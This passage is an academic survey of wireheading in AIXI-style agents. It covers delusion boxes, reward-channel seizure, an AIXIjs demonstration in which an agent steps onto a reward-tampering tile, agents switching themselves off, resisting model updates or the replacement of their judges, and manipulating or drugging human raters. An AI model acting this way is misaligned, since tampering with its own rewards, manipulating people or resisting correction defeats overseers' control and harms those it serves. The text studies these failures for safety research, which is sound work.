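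Ring and Orseau argue this only for a variant of the agent that knows the true environment. The variant uses the true program to predict the result of each action, but it still seeks knowledge because its utility is −ρ(h), computed from the original prior. It therefore chooses actions that lead to the history from which an observer who didn't know the environment would learn the most. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly, and their discussion then states the result for the learner without further argument. This inference isn't safe in general, because a learner may stop exploring too early, as AIXI can.

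A box that could produce random observations would pose a further difficulty. Ring and Orseau define d as a function, so their box cannot toss coins. Hibbard returned to this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), writing that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the real environment if the agent cannot predict that environment and the programs in the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. With a random box, four fresh coin tosses per step would divide ρ(h) by about 16 at each step. A world with any regularity could not reduce ρ(h) as fast, so the agent would have a strong reason to choose the box.

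Experiments with small agents support this. Aslanides and colleagues call an agent with the utility −ρ(h) a Square agent, and distinguish it from one that values only reduced uncertainty. In *AIXIJS*, the master's thesis behind that survey, Aslanides (2016) let both agents explore a gridworld for 200 cycles, with a dispenser that paid out at random three times in four. When the agents had to learn what every tile contained, the uncertainty-reducing agent explored 98.8 per cent of the world on average and the Square agent 86.9 per cent. When they were uncertain only about the dispenser's location, the Square agent found the dispenser and then stayed on it. Its utility did not depend on the reward, but the payouts were the only random events left. An agent that values reduced uncertainty gains nothing from the next toss of a coin it knows to be fair, so a random delusion box should not attract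 it.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2012) objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised, and that a solution should work for the variety of agents people will want to build. A knowledge-seeker has no particular reason to clean a floor once it knows what a clean floor looks like.

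### How much the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard agrees that the arguments "are not complete proofs", despite their formal appearance. He repeats the inequality for the reward maximiser and notes that it holds for any probability distribution over histories, since it depends only on P and the two average rewards. Weighting observation and reward programs separately could therefore change only how quickly P rises.

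For a reward maximiser that knows its environment, the missing proof is short. No policy can get a reward above 1 per step, and the box guarantees exactly 1. Any policy whose expected reward is below 1 at some step is therefore worse than always using the box, and an optimal agent won't follow it. The same reasoning applies to any agent that maximises a number it receives through a channel it controls. The result therefore depends little on AIXI's intelligence, which leaves AIXI's critics and defenders little room to disagree about it.

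It is unclear how a learner comes to know about the box. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and that its estimate of P is "as high as needed". Hibbard says that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, but an agent that maximises reward explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. In the example with a one-step trial, an agent that gave the box a probability of 0.1 per cent would never try it, and might never learn that its estimate was wrong.

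A harsher prior can prevent even low-penalty experiments. In another demonstration from his thesis, Aslanides gave an agent a strong but false belief that the tiles next to its starting corner were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. Waiting in the corner lost it 1 point per step, so it waited there for the whole simulation. An agent with a similar belief about tampering with its own input would leave the delusion box alone, but if the belief extended to the rest of the room, it would do little else of use.

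According to a LessWrong wiki entry by Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued on a mailing list before the paper appeared that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau added a device defined precisely enough to calculate with. They also showed that removing the reward signal doesn't solve the problem, because goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have a motive to falsify their input too.

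Whether to call that behaviour "wireheading" is partly a matter of taste. In the one-page note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box a precise analogy to the rats with electrodes for a reward maximiser, and a natural extrapolation for the other agents, which have no reward signal. All of these agents have the same motive, though, because they judge their success by an input they can write themselves.

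Nobody seems to have published full proofs of all four statements since, and later papers have mostly built on the conclusion. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", which is stronger than what they argued because it drops the condition that the agent must first discover the opportunity. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the box more realistic. Each state s of the world has its own function d_s, which turns the inner reward into the reward that the agent observes. The agent can change this function only by changing the state, instead of writing d as part of its action. For example, a robot that jams its sensor moves the world into a state where d_s returns 1 for every inner reward. This version also covers accidental sensor failures.

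### The wireheading tile in AIXIjs

AIXIjs, a program by Aslanides, runs approximations of AIXI and its relatives in a web browser. In one of its demonstrations, an agent can tamper with its own reward. The environment is a gridworld with a dispenser, like the one in Aslanides and colleagues' survey, where the dispenser gives a reward of 100. The demonstration adds a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors by stepping on it. From then on, every percept carries a reward of about 10^16, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely.

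The agent is AIξ, which follows AIXI's rule but considers a small class of gridworlds instead of all computable environments. Its planner cannot examine every possible future, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of actions and percepts and samples the promising ones more often. The planner looks six cycles ahead.

At first the agent explores normally, searching for the dispenser. When the special tile comes within six steps, it abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. After the modification, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful. Aslanides shows this with one snapshot from before the modification and one from after, but gives no success rate over repeated runs.

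The agent turns towards the tile before it has ever stood on it, so its model of the world must already include the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore makes the same assumption as Ring and Orseau's footnote. It also makes the potential reward very large. Six cycles on a perfect dispenser would bring 600 points, so in principle even a one in ten trillion chance that the tile works would justify the detour. The experiment can't test thresholds such as 0.67 or 0.91, which concern a choice between a good reward and a slightly better one.

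The six-cycle horizon has the opposite effect. If the tile is seven steps away, the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to consider it, and the agent keeps looking for the dispenser as its designer would wish. Someone who watched only that part of the run might think the agent had good intentions, but an agent with the same goal and a longer horizon would have headed for the tile at once.

In a different experiment in the thesis, two agents that sought randomness collected more reward than AIξ, although AIξ should do at least as well as any other agent with the same beliefs. Aslanides gave AIξ's planner more samples, got a similar result, and did not explain it. Small differences between agents in AIXIjs therefore deserve some suspicion, but this is a weaker reason to doubt the preference for 10^16 over 100, because that difference is so large.

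The argument about the box concerns an incomputable agent with perfect planning, but a toy demonstration of this kind can show that the behaviour also occurs in approximate agents. An agent with a crude planner and a short horizon also heads for the tile if it knows about the tile and can reach it, so the behaviour evidently doesn't depend on perfect planning. The demonstration doesn't show how often a learner would discover such an opportunity for itself.

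Agents that learn without explicit planning can show related behaviour. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) extends a model of human and animal drug addiction to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without predicting what the environment will do. The paper derives sufficient conditions for addictive behaviour to emerge and checks them in simulations. A Q-learner can become addicted just by coming across the drug and receiving the reward, without understanding that the drug bypasses its task or having any concept of a reward channel.

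## Utility computed from the interaction history

One response to the problems with rewards is to remove the reward signal. The agent still receives observations, but it scores its own interaction history with a function u that the designer wrote in advance, so there is no teacher-controlled reward for it to seize.

Anja Heinisch proposed computing AIXI's utility from the interaction history in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. Like Hutter, she worried that a clever enough agent could threaten or deceive the person who rewards it, so she replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's action rule with a single utility for the whole history up to the last cycle. She kept the prior and the game-tree search. Hay's *Optimal agents* (2005) had already described agents that maximise any expected utility, with AIXI as an application. Hibbard also starts from a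 utility function on histories.

AIXI is the special case in which the utility function u is the sum of the rewards in the history. This weakens Heinisch's claim that her approach is strictly safer, because a designer may choose that u. Any extra safety has to come from choosing a better one. She concedes that this is harder than giving rewards, since u has to be complete before the agent starts. A designer must anticipate that a robot might sweep dirt under the carpet, while a teacher can withhold the reward after catching it.

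Heinisch gave her agent a finite lifetime and finite sets of actions and percepts, so it has only finitely many possible histories and its expected utility is always finite. An infinite lifetime removes this guarantee. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, showed that if u is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, though he calls one of his assumptions perhaps not so plausible. Utilities can grow faster than the prior's weights shrink. For example, if for every n some hypothesis of weight 2^−n gives a utility of 2^n, each of them adds 1 to the expectation, and the sum diverges.

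### The 2025 construction

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives what seems to be the first rigorous treatment of a general class of utility functions for AIXI. The agent may live forever, and its environments need only output observations.

An environment and a policy together determine how probable each history is. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so some probability may go missing at each step. Wyeth and Hutter assign the probability that goes missing after a finite history h to h itself, as the probability that the interaction stops there. They show that this produces exactly one ordinary probability measure P, which covers finite and infinite histories together and adds up to 1. The function u gives every such history a non-negative number, and the value of a policy π is its expected utility:

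V(π) = Σ_{finite h} P(h) · u(h) + ∫_{infinite h} u(h) dP

Utility-based AIXI is the policy with the highest V when the environment is AIXI's usual mixture.

For the cleaning robot, u might add 2^−t for every step t at which the camera shows a clean floor. A history with clean images only at steps 1 and 3 scores 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and one with clean images throughout scores 1. The robot can compute this score from its own record, without a signal from the ceiling sensor.

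### A goal with no best policy

Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous. Roughly, this means that the distant future must matter less and less. For any infinite history and any positive margin, there must be a step after which nothing that could still happen changes the utility by more than that margin. The robot's function satisfies this condition because everything after step 10 is worth less than 0.001 in total. Since the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, a continuous u is also bounded, which avoids de Blanc's problem.

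If utility is not a continuous function of the history, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and it is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1. If it does so at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.999 at step 1,000. Waiting one more step would always earn more, but waiting forever earns 0, so no policy is best. The history in which the agent waits forever and the one in which it first takes action 1 at step 1,000 are the same for 999 steps, yet their utilities are 0 and 0.999. Utility is not continuous here because the utilities of two such histories don't get closer however long the histories agree.

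In *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Alex Mennen had already used almost the same example to show how a planner would go wrong. At every step the agent compares acting now with the best result it could still approach by waiting, which is always 1, so it waits forever and gets nothing. Mennen proved that a best policy exists if u satisfies a convergence condition much like continuity. For functions that fail it, he suggested choosing a small tolerance at the start, picking any policy that comes within that tolerance of the upper limit, and never reconsidering. With a tolerance of 0.001, the agent could commit to acting at step 2,000.

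Discounting also solves the problem in the example. If the payment at step t is multiplied by 2^−t, acting at step 2 is best, with a value of 1/8.

In the discussion below his post, Mennen considered an agent that doesn't fully trust itself. He gave waiting forever a utility of 1, which makes it the best plan, but added a third action that yields −1,000 if the agent takes it before acting. The benefit of waiting one more step keeps shrinking while the risk of taking the third action by mistake stays the same, so the agent should eventually act. If the risk is one in a billion per step, it should act at about step 1,000.

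An optimal policy can exist even when the utility function isn't continuous. Suppose u is 1 if the robot never breaks a certain vase and 0 otherwise. This function isn't continuous, because a vase that has survived a million steps can still break at the next. But if the robot can keep away from the vase, doing so is optimal. To apply Wyeth and Hutter's theorem, a designer has to make later breakages count for less, which is a strange requirement for someone who cares about the vase.

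### The missing probability as death

The value formula needs a utility for histories that break off, whose meaning is not obvious. In the earlier example of a semimeasure, the prior gave 0.6 to a next symbol of 0 and 0.3 to a next symbol of 1, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret that 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. This 0 arises because a sum of rewards stops growing when the rewards stop, and it is not part of the agent's definition.

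Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the consequences with a "perilous" environment. The agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts 2^−t as much as its face value. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always takes action 2 has a chance of only 2^−t of surviving to collect the reward at step t, so its value is

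2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy wins. Even a single risky action followed by safe ones is worth only 3/4.

This caution depends on the rewards being positive. To isolate the effect more easily, Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent won't take an action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

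Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.8 per step for cleaning and can switch itself off permanently, after which it gets 0. It keeps cleaning. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, cleaning brings −0.2 per step while being off still brings 0, so the robot switches itself off. In a model whose probabilities sum to 1, the subtraction would not change the robot's choice, because every policy would lose the same amount. The subtraction also reverses Hutter's argument that AIXI would avoid hacking its reward if hacking shortened its life, since a shorter life now means a smaller loss.

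Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

Martin and colleagues' results about AIXI itself raise a further doubt. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it only ever observes its own survival. If two hypotheses differ only in that one gives the agent a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, every step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, that weight has fallen by a factor of about 23,000. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero along the history it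 lives through, whatever the true risk. It may go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it, but only if it doesn't jump. A suicidal AIXI that survived several attempts would come to doubt that its method was lethal.

### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real risk of death. Wyeth repeats in the post *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation. The probability is missing because some programs stop producing output, and a program that gets stuck in a loop after predicting a thousand camera images need not have anything to do with a robot's battery.

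They suggest treating the gap as ignorance instead, so the agent makes no assumption about how the remaining 0.1 divides between the two symbols. Under this interpretation, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability measures that give every event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. In the example, the next symbol is 0 with some probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and otherwise it is 1.

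To choose an action, the agent still needs a single number. Wyeth and Hutter get one from the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative u is

∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the guaranteed probability, under the semimeasure ν, that the utility is at least b. Suppose a next symbol of 0 is worth 10 and a next symbol of 1 is worth 4. Both symbols provide a utility of at least 4, so the first 4 units are certain and contribute 4. Only symbol 0 provides the 6 units between 4 and 10, and its guaranteed probability is 0.6, so they contribute 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, for a total of 7.6. An agent gets the same total if it assigns all the probability missing from ν to the worse symbol.

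| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 | 7.2 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case assumed | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 | 7.6 |
| Rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 | 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4 | 8 |

For bounded utilities, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set, so an agent that maximises it picks the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism. One could also look for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities, as in the last row.

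For discounted rewards, the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative numbers and includes 0. Under these conditions, the worst outcome after a prediction breaks off is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

The perilous environment doesn't meet this condition, because its only rewards are 1 and 2. In the worst case, the agent still gets 1 at every step after the predictions stop. The risky policy is therefore guaranteed a value of 1, plus an extra reward of 1 at each step before they stop. With discounting, the extra rewards add 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, so the risky policy has a value of 4/3 and now beats the safe one. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, the risky policy's value drops back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0. The choice between the two policies depends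 on a reward the agent will never see, so it is hard to regard either choice as the agent's considered assessment of the danger.

The Choquet integral removes the sensitivity to the reward range. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst continuation along with all the others, so every policy loses the same amount and the agent has no new reason to seek an early end. A designer who prefers to interpret the gap as death can get a similar result by assigning utilities to finite histories directly, since adding a constant to the utility of every history, finite or infinite, changes no decision. The designer can then also choose how good or bad dying is, whereas the Choquet integral always values a broken-off history at its worst continuation and so cannot represent a death that is worse than every way of living on.

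### Computability

The pessimistic rule also has a computability advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that if u is continuous and both u and the environment are lower semicomputable (can be approximated from below), then the value of the best policy under the Choquet integral is also lower semicomputable.

If death has utility 0, this can fail when rewards are negative. If a procedure has so far found a probability of at least 0.3 for a history with utility −1, that history contributes −0.3 to the estimate. When the bound rises to 0.5, the contribution falls to −0.5, so the earlier figure was not a lower bound. The Choquet integral avoids this by assigning the worst possible utility to all the probability not yet accounted for, so further computation never lowers the estimate.

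The agent is still not computable. If the lower bounds for two policies are 0.4 and 0.5, we can't tell which policy is better, because the first bound may still rise above the second. Wyeth and Hutter add that their result does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, which need only a weaker property. The result may help to prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges to the ideal agent.

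### What the designer gains

Wyeth and Hutter are motivated partly by the concern that AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they give it. They want a class of agents whose final goals can be chosen, ideally with a u that users can specify, and their construction provides one. If u does not depend on rewards, controlling the teacher's button has no value in itself. The agent also cannot alter u through its actions, because u is part of the agent's definition.

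In a physical machine, u would be stored in memory that somebody could overwrite. Heinisch considered agents whose utility function may change while they run, through an accident, a programmer's correction or the agent's own actions. An agent that judges its plans by the utility function it will have at the end takes every chance to install one that assigns maximum utility to every history. An agent that judges plans by its present function has no general reason to do this, but Heinisch objected that it would plan for opportunities that it will predictably not take once its function has changed. She preferred a compromise agent, which weighs the loss under its present function against the gain under the future one and still accepts the change if the gain is large enough.

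Even if nobody can modify the utility function u, an agent can still manipulate the observations that u evaluates. If cleaning the floor takes 10 steps, a robot that cleans it scores about 0.001, while a robot that hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera at step 1 scores 0.5. Gentler discounting would narrow this difference, but the robot with the photograph would still score higher as long as hanging it was quicker than cleaning. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the same incentive to use its delusion box.

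Since u also takes the agent's actions as input, the designer could deduct points for hanging photographs. Mennen thought this only a small improvement, because the agent would exploit any flaw in the prohibition. A robot forbidden to hang a photograph could paint the lens, or leave the photograph where a visitor is likely to hang it. Wyeth doesn't think it is easy to write down a safe but useful utility function, and notes that the paper doesn't attempt it.

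Mennen's remedy was to apply the utility function to the agent's actions and the program that runs the world, instead of to what the agent sees. Heinisch replied that her framework already includes this. The history determines which programs are still possible and how much weight each one gets, so a function of the history can compute the weighted average of their utilities. The robot's u is therefore flawed because it treats the images as accurate, when it could use them as evidence about the floor. But Heinisch added that a designer who scores programs still has to specify which combinations of program and actions involve a delusion box.

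## Utility computed from a model of the world

Suppose a designer wants a robot to rescue a princess, and gives high utility to the camera images that a rescue would produce, which show a tower, a dragon and a princess running free. The robot may get the same images more easily by pointing its camera at a screen and winning a video game, which would then have the same utility as a rescue. The designer can instead make utility depend on the princess herself, so that winning the game has no utility, but the robot then has to work out from its history whether there is a princess and what has happened to her.

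Hibbard designs agents of this second kind in his 2012 paper *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the state of that model. He took the idea from introspection. He can't see or hear his dogs, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content with this even though he can't perceive it. When he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

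### The definition

A model here is a single program q that may use random numbers. The agent picks the most probable one given its history h:

λ(h) = arg max_q P(h | q) · 2^−|q|

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits. A program ranks above one that is 3 bits shorter only if it makes the history more than eight times as probable.

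AIXI instead keeps every program that fits and averages over them, which no computer can do. Hibbard proves in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, that his choice is computable. A program that lists the whole history in a table reproduces it with certainty. Any program longer than this one must score lower, so the agent only has to search a finite number of programs. The search would still take far too long in practice.

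The program has an internal state that changes from step to step. Let z be one possible sequence of these states. Several sequences may fit the same history, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

For the cleaning robot, u_q might be 1 if the floor is clean in z and 0 otherwise. If the robot looks at the floor and its model then gives a probability of 0.9 that the floor is clean, the utility is 0.9. If the probability is instead 0.1 and the robot hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the history includes that action. Under a good model, the photograph accounts for the new image, so the probability and the utility both stay at 0.1.

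The designer has to write the utility function before anyone knows what q will look like. Hibbard therefore has the designer write a specification, which the agent later matches to some part of the model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. A name, an address and photographs might help to identify him. Until some step M, the agent follows a training utility function that makes it explore and learn. Then it matches the specification to its model and starts pursuing the real goal.

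### First example: a variable the agent never sees

The environment in Hibbard's first example has three true-or-false variables. At each step, they change as follows:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent has two observation variables, o and p, which normally show the environment variables s and v. If the agent switches on an action called b, o and p instead show two values the agent chooses, so b is a small delusion box. The agent uses another action, a, to guess the value of a third environment variable, r. Its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The designer doesn't know the name r, so they specify it as "the environment variable that is not observed".

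Unless the 1 per cent event occurs, the variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps (1 stands for true):

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, shown in o | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r, hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v, shown in p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has to discover that r exists. Two true-or-false variables have only four joint values, too few for a cycle of seven. The observation variables can't be storing the position in the cycle either, because if the agent overwrites them for a few steps and then switches b off, the pattern usually resumes as if they had not been overwritten. The environment therefore needs at least three variables of its own.

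Hibbard also wrote a short program that tested 1,458 candidates for the simplest rules that could explain the pattern, and only the true rules explained it. He concludes that the agent will very probably learn the true rules, and the specification then picks out r.

Suppose the agent switches b on and makes both observations permanently true. According to its model, o and p show the agent's own choices while b is on, so they are no evidence about s, r or v. The false percepts can't raise its utility, and they hide the information it needs for its guesses. Since r is always the previous s, an agent that keeps watching knows r and scores 1 at every step. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives 0.99, which is slightly too low.) If b is on for one step, the agent misses one value of s, which it can predict with 99 per cent accuracy, so it loses 0.01. After 70 steps with b on, it would guess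 r correctly about 72 per cent of the time, and after 350 steps about 51 per cent. Hibbard proves that an agent with this model leaves b off.

### Second example: a variable in plain view

In the second example, the agent has one observation variable, o, which normally shows s. The environment sets s by a coin toss, keeps it for four steps, and then tosses again. The agent can again use b to overwrite o. Its utility is 1 if the value it chose for a at the previous step equals s now.

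Here the designer specifies the variable that the agent observes, and the agent might confuse that variable with the observation itself, o. It can learn the difference by overwriting o for a step or two. When it stops, o returns to its earlier value, so something other than o must have stored that value.

Hibbard calculates that an agent that keeps watching predicts s correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. With b always on, the agent can only guess, and averages 0.5. In Hibbard's own framework, however, the agent chooses each action before it sees that step's observation, so the watching agent would have to predict two steps ahead, which lowers its average to 0.75.

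If the utility function compared a with o instead of with s, an agent with the same planner and model would switch b on, set o to match its earlier choice, and score 1 at every step.

### When it pays to look

Hibbard gives a general reason why such agents avoid deluding themselves. To maximise utility, they need more precise probabilities about the state of the environment, so they must keep observing it.

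This is true in both examples because the agent's whole task is to guess a variable. In other tasks, sharper probabilities are useful only if the agent can act on them. Suppose a robot gives a floor a 0.5 chance of being clean. If it looks, the probability will become 1 or 0 with equal chance, which still averages 0.5. Looking raises its expected utility only if it can act on the answer, such as by fetching a mop when the floor is dirty. A robot that can do nothing more for the floor has no reason to use or avoid a delusion box.

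Hibbard writes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and doesn't need to observe any more. But he argues that our universe is random, so agents in it will always have something to learn.

Hibbard proves that an agent won't rewrite its utility function to value false percepts, provided that the environment can't read or change the agent's program and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges the rewrite by its present utility function. In his 2013 note, Hibbard explains in the same way why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his family, and he cares about them now.

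That proof doesn't cover changes built into the agent. A model-based agent must keep improving its model, and each new model may change what its utility function refers to. Suppose a robot's present model classifies only bare floorboards as floor, and the robot predicts that its next model will include carpets too. Under its present utility function, time on carpets is wasted, so the robot has a reason to prevent the update. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition.

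Hibbard's partial remedy is to split the agent in two. The first agent only learns a model of the world and reports it, while separate, harmless programs talk to people on its behalf. Hibbard proves that this agent has no incentive to report a false model, because it scores models only by how well they explain a history that is already fixed. A second agent then acts on the model. The designers can run the first stage for as long as they like to get an accurate model, but the inconsistency returns if the second agent has to update the model later.

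### When the valued state is somebody's opinion

A model-based utility function does not protect against corruption of the reward generator if the state it values is a person's opinion. If the robot's utility is the householder's satisfaction, the robot can raise it by secretly drugging the householder into contentment. Its model would then correctly represent the householder as satisfied, so the utility computed from it would be high.

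In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard tries to prevent this by having people alive today judge the future. The agent simulates a possible future and lets simulated versions of these people explore it and rate it between 0 and 1. Its utility function combines their ratings, with extra weight on raising the lowest ones. Drugging people later would not change these judges, who would presumably dislike such a future.

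But these judges will gradually go out of date. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* compares an agent that serves old values forever to a modern world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. The agent therefore has to update its judges without gaining a reason to manipulate the new ones. Hibbard addresses this problem for an agent with limited computing power in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015).

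### An agent that models its own values

AIXI evaluates an action by looking ahead through everything that could follow. An agent with a slow processor can't evaluate a faster processor this way, because it would have to compute now what it could compute only after the upgrade. Hibbard's self-modelling agent instead learns the value of such upgrades from its own record.

At the current step t, the agent looks back at every earlier step i and calculates the value of what has happened since:

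value(i) = [uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)·uₜ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here uᵢ is the utility at step i, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utilities count for less. The division makes short records comparable with long ones. If γ is 0.5 and the utilities since step i are 1, 0 and 1, the value is 1.25/0.875, or about 1.43. Three utilities of 1 would give a value of 2, the same as an endless series of 1s.

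The agent then adds value(i) to the observation from step i, as if it had perceived both together, and finds the most probable program for this extended history. That program has to predict the values as well as the observations, so it includes a model of the agent's own value calculations. The agent chooses the action with the highest average predicted value at the next step and doesn't plan any further ahead.

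If extra memory has raised the agent's values in the past, the model can predict that more memory will raise them again. The model can also learn this from other agents the agent has watched. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength rises so regularly with search depth that one can estimate an improved program's strength before building it. He calls his design a formal analogue of DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learned to play video games by estimating the value of its moves.

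### The condition against corruption

The utilities in this record come from simulated people, so Hibbard considers two options for which people should judge the results of a past action.

The first is to use the people as they were just before that action. The judges then change as humanity changes, and the agent can learn to follow those changes. Hibbard says that this gives the agent an incentive to modify people, but he doesn't explain how. It isn't obvious, because each action is judged by people it has not yet affected. The incentive probably comes from learning. If the robot flatters people for a hundred steps in a row, people it has already flattered judge the later steps. Flattery then appears in the record alongside high ratings, and the model may predict that more flattery will bring more high ratings.

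The other option is to have the people at one time step judge every past action, and to move that step forward as time passes. The record then shows no connection between the agent's actions and changes in its judges. But the agent chooses actions that please the current judges, and it may find that it can please them more by preventing their replacement, which is the same inconsistency as before.

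Hibbard chooses the first option and adds a penalty. For a past action at step i and a later step n, he defines

δ(n) = (value judged by the people of step n) − (value judged by the people of step i − 1)

Both terms rate the same events, namely everything that has happened since the action, so any difference comes from a change in the judges. A positive δ means that people have become easier to please. He counts an action as corrupting if it raises ratings by changing the people who give them, or by creating new people who are easier to please. The agent's definition must include one of three conditions:

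1. δ(n) is never positive.
2. The sum of all the δ(n) is not positive.
3. The sum is not positive when each δ(n) is multiplied by the number of steps since the judges of step i − 1, so that later changes count for more.

If an action meets the chosen condition, it keeps its ordinary value. If not, its value is 0, the lowest possible. Suppose that three steps have passed since two different actions:

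| δ at the three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −2 | Fails | Holds (sum −1) | Holds (sum −5) |
| −2, 0, 1 | Fails | Holds (sum −1) | Fails (sum 1) |

The first action might be a compliment that people later resent, and the second might be a drug that makes them ill at first and then contented. Only Condition 3 distinguishes them. Hibbard calls Condition 1 the strictest but doesn't say which condition a designer should use.

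All three conditions compare people before and after an action, but they should compare people after the action with what they would have been like without it. Mopping a floor fails Condition 1 if people grow fonder of robots over the following year for unrelated reasons. Showing a family that they enjoy gardening also fails if they rate the same events more highly as a result. An action that makes people harder to please passes, no matter how it does this.

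The paper contains no proof that any of the conditions works. The penalty applies to past actions, and Hibbard acknowledges that whether it prevents similar actions in future depends on how well the model generalises. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead. The estimate would be least reliable for a kind of manipulation that the agent has never tried, because its record contains no penalties for it.

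### Pointing at things in an unread model

Hibbard (2012) assumes that some algorithm can match the designer's specification to the right part of the model. In his first example this is easy, because exactly one variable is unobserved. He admits that there could be several such variables or none, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning until it finds a match. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

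A learned model of a city might have millions of unlabelled variables, and no designer could check which of them the algorithm had chosen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the agent instead communicate with the simulated people through the same channels it uses for real ones. It can then ask the simulated John Smith, in English, to rate a possible future, without having to find the variables that represent his values.

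But people can only rate what they notice. *The Pointers Problem*, an online post about human values, describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks the two worlds about equally. Hibbard's simulated judges can explore a future instead of just looking at pictures, but this helps only if they know where to look.

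Hibbard (2019) looked back on the design in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. He considered it a weakness that his earlier paper did not refer to research on inverse reinforcement learning. He also left open how present people would rate futures in which their own values have changed.

Another objection is that the model may be wrong. Hibbard replies that an agent with a wrong model has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

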